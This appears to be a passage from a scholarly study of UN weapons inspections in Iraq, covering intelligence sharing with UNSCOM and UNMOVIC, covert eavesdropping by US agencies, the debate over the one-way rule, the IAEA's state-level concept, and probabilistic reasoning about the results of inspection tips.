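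From 1996, under the code name Shake the Tree, UNSCOM combined surprise visits to sensitive sites with surveillance of how Iraqi units reacted. *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons* (Mylroie 1998), a newsletter hostile to the Clinton administration, describes the first confrontations. Iraq blocked a team for hours in March 1996, and in June kept another out of a site that seemed to hold Scud missiles. The White House would not threaten force, so Ekéus called off the team and went to Baghdad to negotiate.

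Listening to Iraqi radio was risky because the troops who moved the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same coded frequencies for both jobs. Ekéus told Crossette he had realised that spying on the concealment could lead to charges of spying on Saddam. Early in 1997 he warned members of the Security Council that tracking the weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam, according to Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*. By then inspectors had been recording Iraqi radio traffic for about a year.

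### Who recorded, decoded and kept the results

Lippman and Gellman trace the idea to a trip Ritter made to Israel in 1995. He proposed that Israeli intelligence lend inspectors commercial scanners, which can search all radio frequencies, and digital recorders to carry into Iraq. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported that the United States supplied the scanners. Ekéus approved what he called "special collection missions", which began in early 1996.

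The inspectors recorded coded communications of the Special Security Organization, the Special Republican Guard and other bodies close to Saddam. They could not understand the code, so couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding and translation. Some contained warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were coming, but by the time anyone had translated them, the inspection was over. The officials who spoke to Lippman and Gellman said the recordings had helped UNSCOM understand Iraq's methods, but none said they had led to the discovery of a weapon.

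Ekéus soon found that he was not getting all the results. In September 1996 he met the CIA director, John Deutch, and gave him a memo. In it he wrote that UNSCOM had carried out three collection missions since January and had been "denied access to the data" from them (quoted in Gellman, Washington Post, 6 January 1999). The memo is among the best evidence in the affair because the head of the commission wrote it while the work was going on, more than two years before the scandal. It also shows that Washington was holding back results while UNSCOM's inspectors were still taking the risk of making the recordings.

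In the spring of 1998 the United States took over. Its technicians replaced the portable scanners with automatic monitors that picked out chosen frequencies and relayed the signals through a neighbouring country to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. American officials said the change was made because Ekéus and Butler feared for the lives of inspectors caught with the scanners. Ritter said Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control everything. Both motives may have played a part. Accounts of who planted the monitors also differ. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that the New York Times reported a single CIA agent, Time several operatives from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the Wall Street Journal a device from the NSA. The reporters had evidently heard fragments from different officials.

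After the takeover, UNSCOM received less information, and fewer of its people could see it. Israeli codebreakers had returned complete transcripts, but the NSA sent partial ones. Washington allowed only Butler and Duelfer to see them. It excluded Ritter, whom the Justice Department was investigating over allegations that he had improperly given classified information to Israel. When Ritter resigned in August, he said that UNSCOM had not received a single briefing from the new system. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter. Since he could no longer see the results, he may not have known what Butler received. But others in the commission were also suspicious, and at one point American officials invited some of them to NSA headquarters to inspect the raw material.

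There is strong evidence that UNSCOM ran this operation and that the United States later took it over. American officials confirmed it in January 1999, Ekéus discussed its purpose on the record, and Ritter gave an insider's account. The officials also admitted that Washington had withheld material it considered outside UNSCOM's work, including anything that might help to destabilise the regime, though they said this material had proved of little value. It is unclear whether the United States also withheld information about weapons in 1998, because only the NSA held the full recordings.

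American officials argued that they could not have avoided spying on the regime. One official told Gellman that Saddam's security apparatus and the apparatus that hid the weapons were "one and the same", so nobody could listen to one without hearing the other. They were right about the collection, and Ekéus had foreseen the problem. But this doesn't explain why Washington alone should decide what to do with the recordings. Ritter told Lynch that if his team came across anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". Inspectors who hold the recordings can discard what they have no right to use, but they lose that choice when a provider decodes the recordings and sends back extracts.

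### The antennas in the camera relays

On 2 March 1999 Gellman reported that American intelligence had also run a separate eavesdropping channel inside UNSCOM for three years, without either chairman knowing. It used video cameras that inspectors had installed at Iraqi factories and laboratories. At first inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, using relay stations to boost the signal.

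According to Gellman's March report, the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that could pick up microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their forces in the field. Microwaves usually travel in a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next, and aircraft and satellites have trouble catching them. UNSCOM's relay network gave the technicians a reason to put equipment close to the beams.

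The system's main designer was a military intelligence engineer who made repeated maintenance trips to Iraq between September 1995 and June 1996. He told UNSCOM so little about his work that its director of operations, Colonel James Moore of the US Air Force, clashed with him repeatedly. Washington eventually recalled Moore. At least two other technicians worked for the CIA's clandestine service. Gellman's sources said the CIA had told Duelfer, so that headquarters staff would not interfere, but had not told Ekéus or Butler. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

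American officials told Gellman they did this because they wanted their own access to Iraqi military communications and did not want to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. They had considered the danger of discrediting arms control and decided that discovery was unlikely. This channel picked up ordinary army traffic, so the claim that the two targets could not be separated does not apply to it. An UNSCOM inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops.

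The evidence for this channel is good but weaker than the evidence for the scanners. Gellman relied on unnamed officials and on documents about the operation, but gave dates, job titles and a plausible technical explanation. The US government asked him to withhold the names of three technicians, which would make little sense if the story were false. In January a senior American official had insisted that nobody on UN teams was a US agent, but in March spokesmen for four parts of the government would not repeat any flat denial. Gellman also reported that an Iranian agent had noticed coded transmissions from the UN's Baghdad headquarters, that Britain had intercepted the agent's message, and that the NSA did not answer when its British counterpart asked about it in May 1997. This came from the same reporter's sources, so it does not independently confirm the story.

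Ekéus did not believe it. He told Gellman that the relay stations stood in the open under Iraqi control, and that Iraqi counterintelligence staff were always taking them apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong. This is a serious objection, although Iraqi technicians may not have recognised an extra antenna in equipment built to receive and send radio signals. Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Annan, the UN Secretary-General, and both UNSCOM chairmen denied any knowledge of such an operation. If Gellman's sources were right, they would not have known about it. The story is probably true, but no one involved confirms it under his own name in these accounts.

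### Denials and admissions

The American account changed as the leaks continued. Until 7 January 1999 officials denied using intelligence gathered with UNSCOM for American purposes. They then confirmed the scanner operation, to rebut the charge that they had misused the commission, and said that Security Council resolutions called on governments to assist it. On 23 February a State Department spokesman still dismissed charges of espionage inside UNSCOM, saying they could serve only Iraqi propaganda. After Gellman's second story another spokesman, James Rubin, declined to comment on it, but said Iraq was a unique case and no precedent because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. Under a voluntary arrangement, however, a government can refuse inspectors, which gives it more reason to worry about what they might be carrying.

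RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reported that Butler answered "Absolutely not!" when asked in January whether UNSCOM had spied or helped others to spy. He told Gellman that he had never approved help that served a government's own purposes. This is hard to reconcile with the American officials' statement that he was one of two people at UNSCOM who received the NSA's transcripts. He may have thought it was enough that his own purpose was disarmament. In July he told Scoblic that there was a credible argument that someone had added "an extra circuit" to equipment lent to UNSCOM, and that he could not know what people had done behind his back. He also said that he had refused some proposals and that the commission had relied less on intelligence agencies in 1998 than in the two years before. That may be true of the number of operations, but the most sensitive one left UNSCOM's control that year.

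Annan's advisers told Gellman anonymously that the Secretary-General had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had directly helped the United States to build a collection system, in breach of its mandate. The same day, his spokesman said that Annan's office had "only rumours". Some of the advisers admitted that Annan was trying to push Butler to resign, which gave them a motive for talking to reporters. But two days later American officials confirmed that the eavesdropping had taken place and that Washington had kept some of the results.

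Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years. In a written complaint, which mentions a letter of November 1998 to the Secretary-General, it accused them of gathering information on the army, the Republican Guard, the presidential sites and the economy. Most of its detailed examples were minor. In one, a member of a missile team photographed a passing train loaded with military equipment. In another, helicopter crew used their own cameras over a barracks. Iraq also objected to visits to furniture, bicycle and soft-drink factories, although inspectors had to check ordinary factories because much weapons equipment also has civilian uses. It mentioned listening equipment brought in under UN immunity but described no particular device. Iraqi officials would surely have listed the antennas in the relay stations first if they had found them, so they seem to have been right about the spying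 without having found the evidence.

### The December strikes and the 1999 panel

Iraq had stopped the inspections well before these stories appeared. It banned them on 5 August 1998 and the monitoring of declared sites on 31 October, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. It readmitted the inspectors in November, under threat of attack, but obstructed them again. In mid-December Butler reported this to the Security Council in stark terms. Malone, a scholar of the UN, writes in *Goodbye UNSCOM* that American officials appear to have seen the report before Annan did. Butler withdrew his staff on the night of 15 December without consulting Annan. The United States and Britain attacked Iraq with aircraft and missiles from 16 to 19 December, without asking the Council for new authority.

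UNSCOM had listened in on some of the places they bombed, including the offices of the Special Security Organization and the home of the man who ran both the concealment and Saddam's protection. Lynch could not establish whether the United States had chosen these targets using the recordings. Dixon, in the Australian newspaper Green Left, relays a London Times report in which officials said some of the intelligence had been used. This is second-hand, and American planners could have chosen well-known security headquarters without UNSCOM's help. But the suspicion itself was damaging for later inspectors, because a state that expects inspections to produce a target list has a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

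After the strikes Iraq would not let UNSCOM return. On 12 January Butler suspended the U-2 flights, and the next day France proposed replacing the commission with a body whose independence would be more secure. In February Butler announced that he would not seek another term. By then the Council had set up a panel, chaired by the Brazilian ambassador, Celso Amorim, to consider what should come next.

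The panel reported on 27 March. It found that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone but that gaps remained, especially in biology. It recommended monitoring that would be "if anything, more intrusive" than before. Of its 20 members, 14 came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, which helps explain the support for strong inspections. The panel also advised the inspectorate to use UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible, and to use its monitoring only to carry out the Council's resolutions. The Council followed the advice on staff when it created UNMOVIC that December.

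A rule that UNSCOM use only UN employees would have made it harder for intelligence technicians to enter Iraq as the relay system's builders did, but not impossible, since a secret service can also recruit someone on the UN's payroll. Not everyone on loan put his own government first. Moore, the officer who objected to the engineer's secrecy, was an American on loan. UNSCOM also needed someone of its own who understood the relay equipment well enough to open it and check what was inside.

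### Why UNSCOM ended

The dates do not support the journalist Seymour Hersh's explanation of why inspections stopped. Hersh, whom Malone quotes with approval, concluded that the Americans had hijacked the UN's intelligence work and that as a result "Saddam survived but UNSCOM did not". But Iraq had been blocking teams since 1991, years before anyone planted an eavesdropping antenna. It ended cooperation in the autumn of 1998, and the bombing came before the first detailed reports of the eavesdropping.

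Iraq's own choices matter most here. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission*, Butler told the Council in May 1998 that access to sites had improved enough to lift travel restrictions on Iraqi officials, but that Iraq had still not handed over records he had asked for. In August Iraq rejected further checks on its chemical weapons as endless and trivial. It could have answered the questions about VX without letting inspectors near Saddam's bodyguards.

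American policy gave Iraq less reason to answer them. Malone suggests that Iraqi leaders had concluded that no amount of compliance would turn the United States from its main aim of removing Saddam. An October 1998 Wall Street Journal article, quoted by Mylroie, described the top American priority as keeping sanctions for as long as he held power. Washington had also become less willing to back the inspections. In January 1998 it asked Butler to withdraw Ritter from Baghdad and drop a search of the Special Security Organization's headquarters. That spring it decided to slow the most controversial inspections, so that a blocked team could not pull the United States into a war. It also took control of the listening operation at that time.

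The Security Council was already divided before the scandal. By the autumn of 1997 Russia and France were leading calls to replace active disarmament with long-term monitoring and to lift the sanctions. Butler told Scoblic in 1999 that Russia, China, France and Malaysia wanted to end the matter, that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands were in a minority, and that the remaining members were looking for a diplomatic way out. When Scoblic asked what UNSCOM had needed, if not a show of force, Butler said that unity in the Council would have helped.

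The scandal did more to prevent UNSCOM's return. After the December strikes, its opponents wanted a new chairman and a new organisation. The United States might have resisted by defending the commission's independence, but newspapers were now reporting that American agencies had undermined it. Still, Annan reportedly believed even before the January stories appeared that UNSCOM would need new limits and new leadership if it was to go back. The revelations probably turned a likely change into a certain one, and they shaped the rules for the successor's staff. They explain much less about Iraq's refusal to cooperate, since Iraq also kept out UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN, until it faced the threat of an American invasion in November 2002.

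## Rules for receiving and protecting intelligence

The Security Council gave Hans Blix 45 days from his appointment to propose how UNMOVIC should work. He submitted a plan on 6 April 2000, and the Council's members approved it a week later (*Letter dated 13 April 2000 from the President of the Security Council*, 2000). Its rules on intelligence closely follow the advice of the Amorim panel, which had studied how inspections might resume after UNSCOM. In its UN report, the panel argued that governments would share more if they trusted the inspectorate to protect their sources, as Carnegie and Carson later argued about the IAEA. It also wanted to stop anyone from using the monitoring system for purposes outside the Council's resolutions. These aims can conflict, because the governments with the most to share may also be the most tempted to misuse the system.

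### Authority to use outside information

An inspectorate needs the right to act on information that it did not collect. If its mandate does not address this, an inspected state can refuse a visit by arguing that the request came from a rival's spies.

In resolution 1284 the Council asked states only to cooperate fully with UNMOVIC and the IAEA, and Blix treated this as his authority to accept intelligence. In November 2002 the Council explicitly asked states for any information on banned programmes and invited them to recommend sites to inspect and people to interview (*UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, Arms Control Today, 2002).

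The IAEA's authority is older and vaguer. Under Article VIII of its Statute, members should give the agency information they think would help it, but the article deals mostly with scientific exchange. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, the agency can request a special inspection if it finds the information from the state inadequate. Neither text mentions intelligence. The agency's use of it grew after the Gulf War. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections, and a year later it looked at American satellite images before voting on North Korea. In states that accept the Additional Protocol, inspectors can follow up a discrepancy in the state's declaration, but they must normally let the state explain before demanding access.

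The 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions, which has not entered into force, openly allows the use of national intelligence. A member requesting an on-site inspection can support its request with data from the treaty's monitoring stations, information from its national technical means, or both. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve the inspection, so the requesting state has to reveal enough to persuade dozens of governments, some of them friendly to the accused. The IAEA's practice of taking confidential briefings protects sources better. When China signed the treaty, it declared that it opposed the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty.

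### One office and a short list of readers

In Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*, an interview from June 2000, Blix said he had the impression that intelligence had entered UNSCOM by many routes and that different groups had handled it, but that he had not investigated. Under his plan, which the United Nations (2000) circulated as a Council document, governments could give intelligence only to the chairman or to a new Office for Outside Information. The official in charge had to assess each item critically and could share sensitive material only with the chairman and people the chairman named, so even the official's head of division had no automatic right to see it.

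In the interview, Blix said that providers would decide whether their information went beyond him and this official, and whether inspectors could use it to choose a site or prepare a question. He said he had worked this way at the IAEA. The written plan gives providers no such veto, so the evidence for it is Blix's own account.

If one official receives all the intelligence, that person has a better chance of noticing that two services are repeating the same informant. Leaks are also easier to trace when few people have read a document. But the official may not know enough biology or missile engineering to judge a tip, and Blix accepted that he would sometimes need help from a specialist. The official can also mistakenly keep a good tip from the inspectors who would have understood it. The provider's veto could let a government allow inspectors to use the tips that suit its policy and block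 the rest.

The choice of gatekeeper matters for the same reasons. Ekéus, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq: A New Approach* (2002), wrote that the gatekeeper should have a background in intelligence and come from Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, because the Americans trusted those countries' services. A Canadian and then a Briton had headed UNSCOM's information unit. Such an appointment would reassure the United States, the main provider, but to a Russian or Iraqi official it would look as if America's closest allies were choosing what inspectors saw. Blix put more weight on scepticism. He thought there was almost as much disinformation as valid information, and he refused to take any intelligence until he had hired his own expert to examine it. In March 2000 he said that inspectors needed several sources, according to International Information Programs, a US government information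 service.

### Who employs the inspectors

Blix's plan replaced most of the staff governments had lent to UNSCOM with staff paid by the UN, including specialists called up for a single mission from a roster of people UNMOVIC had trained. The chairman could accept an expert paid by a government only in special circumstances and had to approve each one himself. Article 100 of the UN Charter would bind the staff paid by the UN, and it also forbids governments to try to influence them.

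The panel had also looked at equipment. American technicians had reportedly hidden antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations. The panel recommended set specifications for all monitoring equipment, including power units, and more independent purchasing. Blix made one division of UNMOVIC responsible for installing and maintaining all the equipment, though UNMOVIC could still obtain equipment from governments.

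As inspectors were preparing to return to Iraq, Blix had about 270 staff from 44 countries, a quarter of whom had worked for UNSCOM. The Irish Times' *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'* listed 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons. Blix would not guarantee that none of his staff was a spy, and said the Iraqis would not have believed him if he had.

The policy led to a loss of experience. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, and those who remained had to compete for the new posts. Blix told Arms Control Today that some governments wanted none of them hired, and that he had insisted on keeping some institutional memory. According to a report of a talk at the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Council members pressed him to exclude experienced arms control specialists to placate Iraq. Albright and Hinderstein (2002), in *Understanding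 the Recent Draft US/British Security Council Resolution on Iraq*, called the civil-servant rule a mistake and favored letting inspectors remain employees of their home institutions.

Borrowing scientists makes recruitment easier, because a weapons laboratory will more readily lend a scientist for six weeks than lose one. But the provider still controls a borrowed scientist's salary and promotion. UN employment removes only part of that influence, because a specialist who hopes to return to a national laboratory still has reason to please it. But it makes the specialist's duty clear, so a chairman can dismiss someone for reporting to a government without first arguing about whether that was allowed.

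### Penalties for leaks

The Amorim panel wanted every employee to sign an enforceable service agreement. Blix's plan contained strict confidentiality rules but no scale of penalties. In interviews, the only penalty he mentioned was dismissal, which he said he would impose on anyone he found working for another agency.

Dismissal is a weak threat to someone whose real employer is an intelligence service. The UN can waive an official's immunity so that a national court can try the case, but a government is very unlikely to prosecute a citizen for passing it secrets. An inspectorate could refuse to hire anyone else from the official's country, though this would punish honest candidates and might lead the country to stop providing intelligence.

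Because punishment is so uncertain, the inspectorate has to rely on limiting what each person knows. UNMOVIC's plan restricted access to its database and to information about the sites, targets and timing of inspections. An inspector who learns the destination on the morning of the visit has little time to warn anyone. But inspectors may then arrive without the background they need to recognise what they see, and the panel had urged UNSCOM's successor to brief them as fully as security allowed.

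### The one-way rule

The panel recommended in 1999 that the relationship with intelligence providers should be "one-way only". Blix put this rule into his plan, which the Council approved. Intelligence would flow from governments to UNMOVIC, and only on matters within its mandate.

Both the panel and Blix wanted inspectors to be able to communicate with intelligence providers. Under the plan, staff could ask a provider to clarify a tip and could tell it what kind of information would help. Any such question reveals something. If an inspector asks which of two buildings an informant meant, the provider can guess that a team has visited the site or soon will. Blix (2002) acknowledged this difficulty in his remarks to the Council on 28 October 2002. According to the text, he said that UNMOVIC was not engaged in "quid pro quo activities", but that it needed a dialogue with providers and must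 use its own judgement about anything beyond telling them what it was looking for.

### The American proposal for seats on the teams

A month earlier the United States and Britain had circulated a draft resolution that would have given the Council's permanent members much more. In the text published by CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions on Iraq, any permanent member could ask to put its own representatives on any inspection team, with the same rights as the other inspectors. It could also recommend sites to inspect, people to interview and data to collect, and "receive a report on the results".

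The draft went further than UNSCOM's practice. The representatives would have served their governments, whereas Ekéus had stopped team leaders on loan from reporting directly to Washington. The draft also made the representatives an exception to the inspectors' right to choose their own teams, so Blix probably could not have refused them. Because all five permanent members could have sent representatives, Washington would have had to accept Russians on surprise inspections, even though UNSCOM's staff suspected that Russians had warned Iraq of some earlier ones.

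Albright and Hinderstein thought the one-way rule had apparently prompted this demand. That is an inference from the timing and the text, but it is plausible, because a government that gets no report from inspectors has good reason to want a representative on the team. They still opposed the demand because inspectors and government representatives might have conflicting aims, and suggested that UNMOVIC instead share its findings with key governments in confidence.

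A later draft, published by Global Policy Forum, dropped the seats and let the inspectorates choose all their own personnel. On 28 October Blix told the Council that the clause on choosing teams was perhaps redundant. In November, UN News' *Security Council discusses latest draft resolution on Iraq, plans further talks* (2002) reported that he had confirmed the text now took account of UNMOVIC's comments, though he did not say which ones.

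Under the final Resolution 1441, governments could still recommend sites and people, but the inspectorates would report the results to the whole Council. A state that provided a tip would still get feedback, but no longer privately. It would learn the results at the same time as Russia, France and Syria.

### The case against the rule

The Institute for Science and International Security, the American research group that Albright headed, argued that cutting off information to governments would make the inspections worse. A government may have satellite images, an intercept and an informant's report that all concern one factory. If inspectors visit and tell the government what they found, its analysts can correct their assessment of the factory and send a better tip. If an informant's claims repeatedly prove false, the government learns to distrust everything else he has told it. If the inspectors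 don't report back, it may keep passing them his false claims.

The institute gave two further reasons. Governments will share more readily if they can see that inspectors use their information well. Also, if inspectors tell a government which machines have turned up in Iraq, it can trace the supplier, prosecute a company that broke export laws and tell inspectors what else the company sold. The institute distinguished this from spying, which it defined as using inspections to collect intelligence unrelated to the inspectors' mandate.

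Ekéus agreed from experience. He wrote that more than 30 governments had given UNSCOM information but fewer than five did so regularly, and he considered feedback essential to keeping providers. They needed to learn how useful the inspectors had found their intelligence, through an exchange kept confidential from other governments. Jessica Mathews, the Carnegie Endowment's president, wrote in the same collection that agencies would not supply a flow of information without such feedback. Albright and Hinderstein added that the IAEA's Iraq team used to send Iraq's long technical declarations to key governments, whose specialists suggested what to check next.

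These witnesses knew the work, and Albright had cooperated with the IAEA's team from 1992 to 1997. But they were defending the methods of their own period, and none showed that a provider had stopped sharing because it got no feedback. UNSCOM's listening operation is evidence that feedback does not guarantee fair treatment, since Washington held back some of the results.

### The case for it

Blix argued that governments needed nothing in return for a tip beyond the inspection, because they wanted inspectors to visit the most suspicious places. His argument is persuasive for a government that wants a weapon found and destroyed, but less so for one that wants to know whether its informant is lying.

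A better argument against trading findings for tips is that it gives inspectors a reason to collect whatever their best providers want. This can happen without a spy on the team, if a chief inspector knows that a few extra photographs of an air-defence site would please a government whose help he needs next month. The inspectorate also loses control of a finding once the finding is shared, which is why the strikes of December 1998 cast suspicion on UNSCOM's work.

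The rule is also easy to explain. Iraq could not check what UNMOVIC told Washington, but it could understand a promise to tell Washington nothing. Once the inspectorate allows exceptions, outsiders have to trust whoever decides on them. Blix's "judgement" about the permitted dialogue was already such an exception.

### Whether controlled feedback can satisfy both sides

The institute proposed two-way sharing "under a controlled procedure" but left the procedure mostly undefined. How much information an intelligence provider needs in return depends on what it wants to learn.

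An intelligence service can check an informant with very little information from inspectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the service thinks an informant is as likely to be reliable as not, and that inspectors confirm 60 per cent of a reliable informant's tips and 10 per cent of an unreliable one's. The chance that three tips in a row fail is 0.4³, or 0.064, if he is reliable, and 0.9³, or 0.729, if he is not. After three failures the service should cut its estimate that he is reliable from 50 per cent to 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.729), or about 8 per cent. Inspectors need only tell the service whether each tip was confirmed, without handing over photographs, names or floor plans.

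Even telling a government that its tip was correct can do harm, because it may confirm a bombing target. The inspectors could withhold that reply until they had removed or destroyed what they found and reported it to the Council. Telling a government that its tip was wrong is usually safer, and it exposes sources who fabricate information. But governments were less likely to learn of a wrong tip from the Council's reports, because Blix told the Council he expected to report only significant results. Without a private reply, a government might never learn that the warehouse it had identified was empty.

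A provider could also submit weak tips about places that interest its air force, to learn what inspectors find there. To prevent this, inspectors would have to answer only about sites they had chosen to visit on their own assessment, and only about banned weapons. They would also need to record each answer so that an auditor could later check that no government had received more than the rules allowed.

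Feedback on these terms would address most of the institute's concerns about bad sources while giving a provider little it could misuse. It would not provide the close collaboration that Albright and Hinderstein wanted, in which national specialists study the inspectors' files, or meet all the institute's requests on procurement. To trace a smuggled machine, inspectors have to give the supplier country a serial number or a description. They could justify sharing those details as part of a question asked for their own investigation, which the rule already allowed.

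A hostile state would still have to trust the audit without being able to check it. The stricter rule was reasonable for UNMOVIC in 2000, a year after the revelations about UNSCOM, because Iraq had not yet agreed to admit any inspectors. An inspectorate with a better reputation could reasonably give limited answers, and would probably get better tips in return.

### Confidentiality at the IAEA

Blix told Arms Control Today that under the IAEA's safeguards agreements, the information a state gives the agency is confidential, while UNMOVIC had no such agreement with Iraq and reported to the members of the Council. An IAEA inspector who passes a state's data to an intelligence provider therefore breaks the agency's promise to that state. The model Additional Protocol also requires the agency to keep a "stringent regime" against disclosure, including conditions of employment for staff and procedures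 for handling breaches. The Board approves this regime and reviews it periodically.

These rules bind the agency and its staff, but a provider keeps its own copy of whatever it hands over and can leak it. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes how the Associated Press published a document on Iran's alleged weapons work that officials of a country critical of Iran had leaked. Hibbs concluded from conversations with unnamed people who might know that the agency had probably already evaluated the document. If he was right, the agency could not defend its assessment without confirming that it had the document, and Director General Yukiya Amano refused to say whether it did. Iran later accused the agency itself of leaks.

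### The dispute over the state-level concept

In 2012 the argument about intelligence moved from individual cases to the whole safeguards system. The IAEA had traditionally planned inspections facility by facility, according to the amount and type of nuclear material in each. Under its state-level concept, it would consider a country as a whole, work out how that country might obtain material for a bomb, and concentrate its checks on those routes. This required information on research, imports and industry that nuclear material accounts do not contain. The agency saw the concept partly as a way to cope with more nuclear activity on a budget that members would not increase.

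Russian diplomats called the method "intelligence-driven" instead of "information-driven". According to Hibbs, Russia objected to Amano's November 2011 report, based partly on members' intelligence, that Iran had probably worked on a weapon. Russia also disliked how the agency had handled information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran, and American intelligence on the secret Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow had taken Russia by surprise in 2009. Russia feared that bad information would give the United States cover to interfere in countries where Russia had allies, and it wanted member states to approve the new method formally. Hibbs drew partly on what diplomats had said in closed meetings, and wrote that the details of Russia's objections were unclear.

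Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, went further. Claiming to speak for more than a hundred non-aligned countries, he said that the West wanted access to the national security affairs of developing states. Iran had a quarrel to pursue, but governments without one also had reason to ask how the agency would choose where to look, because it had told them that each country would get its own programme of checks and could not negotiate it. In September 2012 members asked Amano to explain the concept to the Board. That December he said that the concept had basic support, but that members were asking "how far we should go".

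The secretariat's first report, in August 2013, did not settle the matter, and a longer one followed a year later. In it the secretariat assured states that the concept created no new rights or obligations for them or the agency, and that it would consult them when drawing up their programmes. It listed the factors it would use to distinguish between countries, such as the size of their nuclear industry and the type of safeguards agreement they had, and promised to use safeguards information only for safeguards. The Board took note of the report in September 2014, and the General Conference, in which all members sit, welcomed the clarifications.

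Russia and the other critics got a public list of factors and a written limit on the use of information, but they did not get a ban on intelligence or a vote on individual tips. The secretariat still decided whether information from a member state was credible. Hibbs had argued in 2012 that the agency's reputation in such cases depended on its Director General, and the 2014 assurances did little to change that.

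## Checking tips and documents: Iraq, 2002 to 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003, the day before the American-led invasion. In those sixteen weeks they tested several of the claims that American and British leaders were using to argue for war. During the occupation, American search teams could go wherever they liked, so it is possible to check the tips and the inspectors' conclusions against what was there.

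### What the tips led to

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Blix later spoke of about 700 inspections at 500 sites, as quoted by the blog Crooks and Liars, but he was probably rounding from memory. Many visits did not begin with a tip. The IAEA already knew 121 of its 148 sites from earlier inspections.

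Governments were slow to share intelligence at first. Blix asked the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, for intelligence, and more came after the Security Council passed resolution 1441 in November. In *Interview with Hans Blix* (Arms Control Today, June 2003), he said that by about January he had no complaint about the number of sites governments were suggesting, but that the sites were not interesting. His teams had gone to "a lot of sites" on such tips and found something in only three cases, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction.

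He gave no total in that interview, and the Los Angeles Times (2003) quotes him that month as saying only "a great many". One tip in ten led to something if he meant thirty sites, or one in twenty if he meant sixty.

According to an article on the IAEA's website, he said in 2004 that the three finds were a stash of nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty chemical warheads. The inspectors had found the documents, about 2,000 pages, at an Iraqi scientist's home on 16 January 2003. Most concerned lasers, including their use to enrich uranium, and some had classification marks. But according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003), Director General ElBaradei's report to the Security Council on 14 February, they dealt only with activities and sites the agency already knew about. They seemed to be the scientist's personal files.

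The tip about the documents was accurate, and it fitted a wider intelligence claim that Iraq was hiding official papers in private houses. Blix could not tell whether the scientist was part of such a scheme or had just taken his work home. The inspectors never found a second stash. Blix was equally unsure about the warheads. His teams found twelve and then, he thought, four more, and he told the Council that they might be part of a larger hidden stock or the remains of one that was long gone. By June he leaned towards thinking they were remains.

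### What an empty visit proves

Inspectors can find nothing at a site because the tip was false, they missed something, or the state had cleared the site. How much finding nothing should change their view of the tip depends on how likely each explanation is.

If half of 100 tips are true, and inspectors find evidence 70 per cent of the time when a tip is true and never when it is false, they will on average find evidence at 35 sites and nothing at 65. Of those 65 sites, 15 had a true tip, so one visit that finds nothing cuts the chance that a tip is true from 50 per cent to 15/65, or about 23 per cent. A second visit to the 65 sites would find evidence at 70 per cent of those 15, leaving on average 4.5 true tips among the 54.5 sites where inspectors had still found nothing. The chance that a tip is true after two such visits is therefore 4.5/54.5, or about 8 per cent.

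The second figure is correct only if the second visit still has a 70 per cent chance of success, regardless of why the first one failed. A team that returns to the same rooms with the same instruments will probably miss a hidden cellar it missed before.

The starting figure also matters. Blix pointed out in the interview that UNSCOM had hardly ever found a weapon that Iraq had really concealed, and that it had done the vast majority of its destruction before the end of 1994. Someone who gave weight to that history would have started well below 50 per cent. A single empty visit would lower a starting figure of 20 per cent to about 7 per cent.

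This calculation no longer holds if Iraq cleaned sites before inspectors arrived. Suppose it had cleared 25 of the 50 true sites so thoroughly that no visit could find anything there. Inspectors would find evidence at 17.5 of the other 25, and nothing at the remaining 32.5 true sites or the 50 false ones. After one empty visit, the chance that a tip was true is still 39 per cent. A second empty visit lowers it only to 35 per cent, and no number of further visits can take it below a third, because inspectors can never distinguish the 25 cleared sites from the 50 false ones.

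Cleaning on that scale would have been hard in Iraq, at least for large items. Blix did not believe that Iraq had penetrated his organisation, but Iraqi officials watched which way the inspectors' cars went when they left their Baghdad hotel and could warn sites further along the road. He thought a few hours' warning was enough to remove documents or vials, but not to take apart a missile programme or move a large amount of chemical weapons. Finding no weapons at a depot was therefore better evidence that none had been there than finding no documents in an office. However, Iraq had known for months that inspectors might return, which was enough time to move almost anything.

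Inspectors can reduce the problem by looking for traces that remain after cleaning. By mid-February UNMOVIC had taken more than 200 chemical and more than 100 biological samples. It had tested three quarters of them, and the results matched Iraq's declarations, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the war. Blix's staff were also planning random road checks, supported by helicopters, in case Iraq was keeping weapons moving on trucks, but the war began first.

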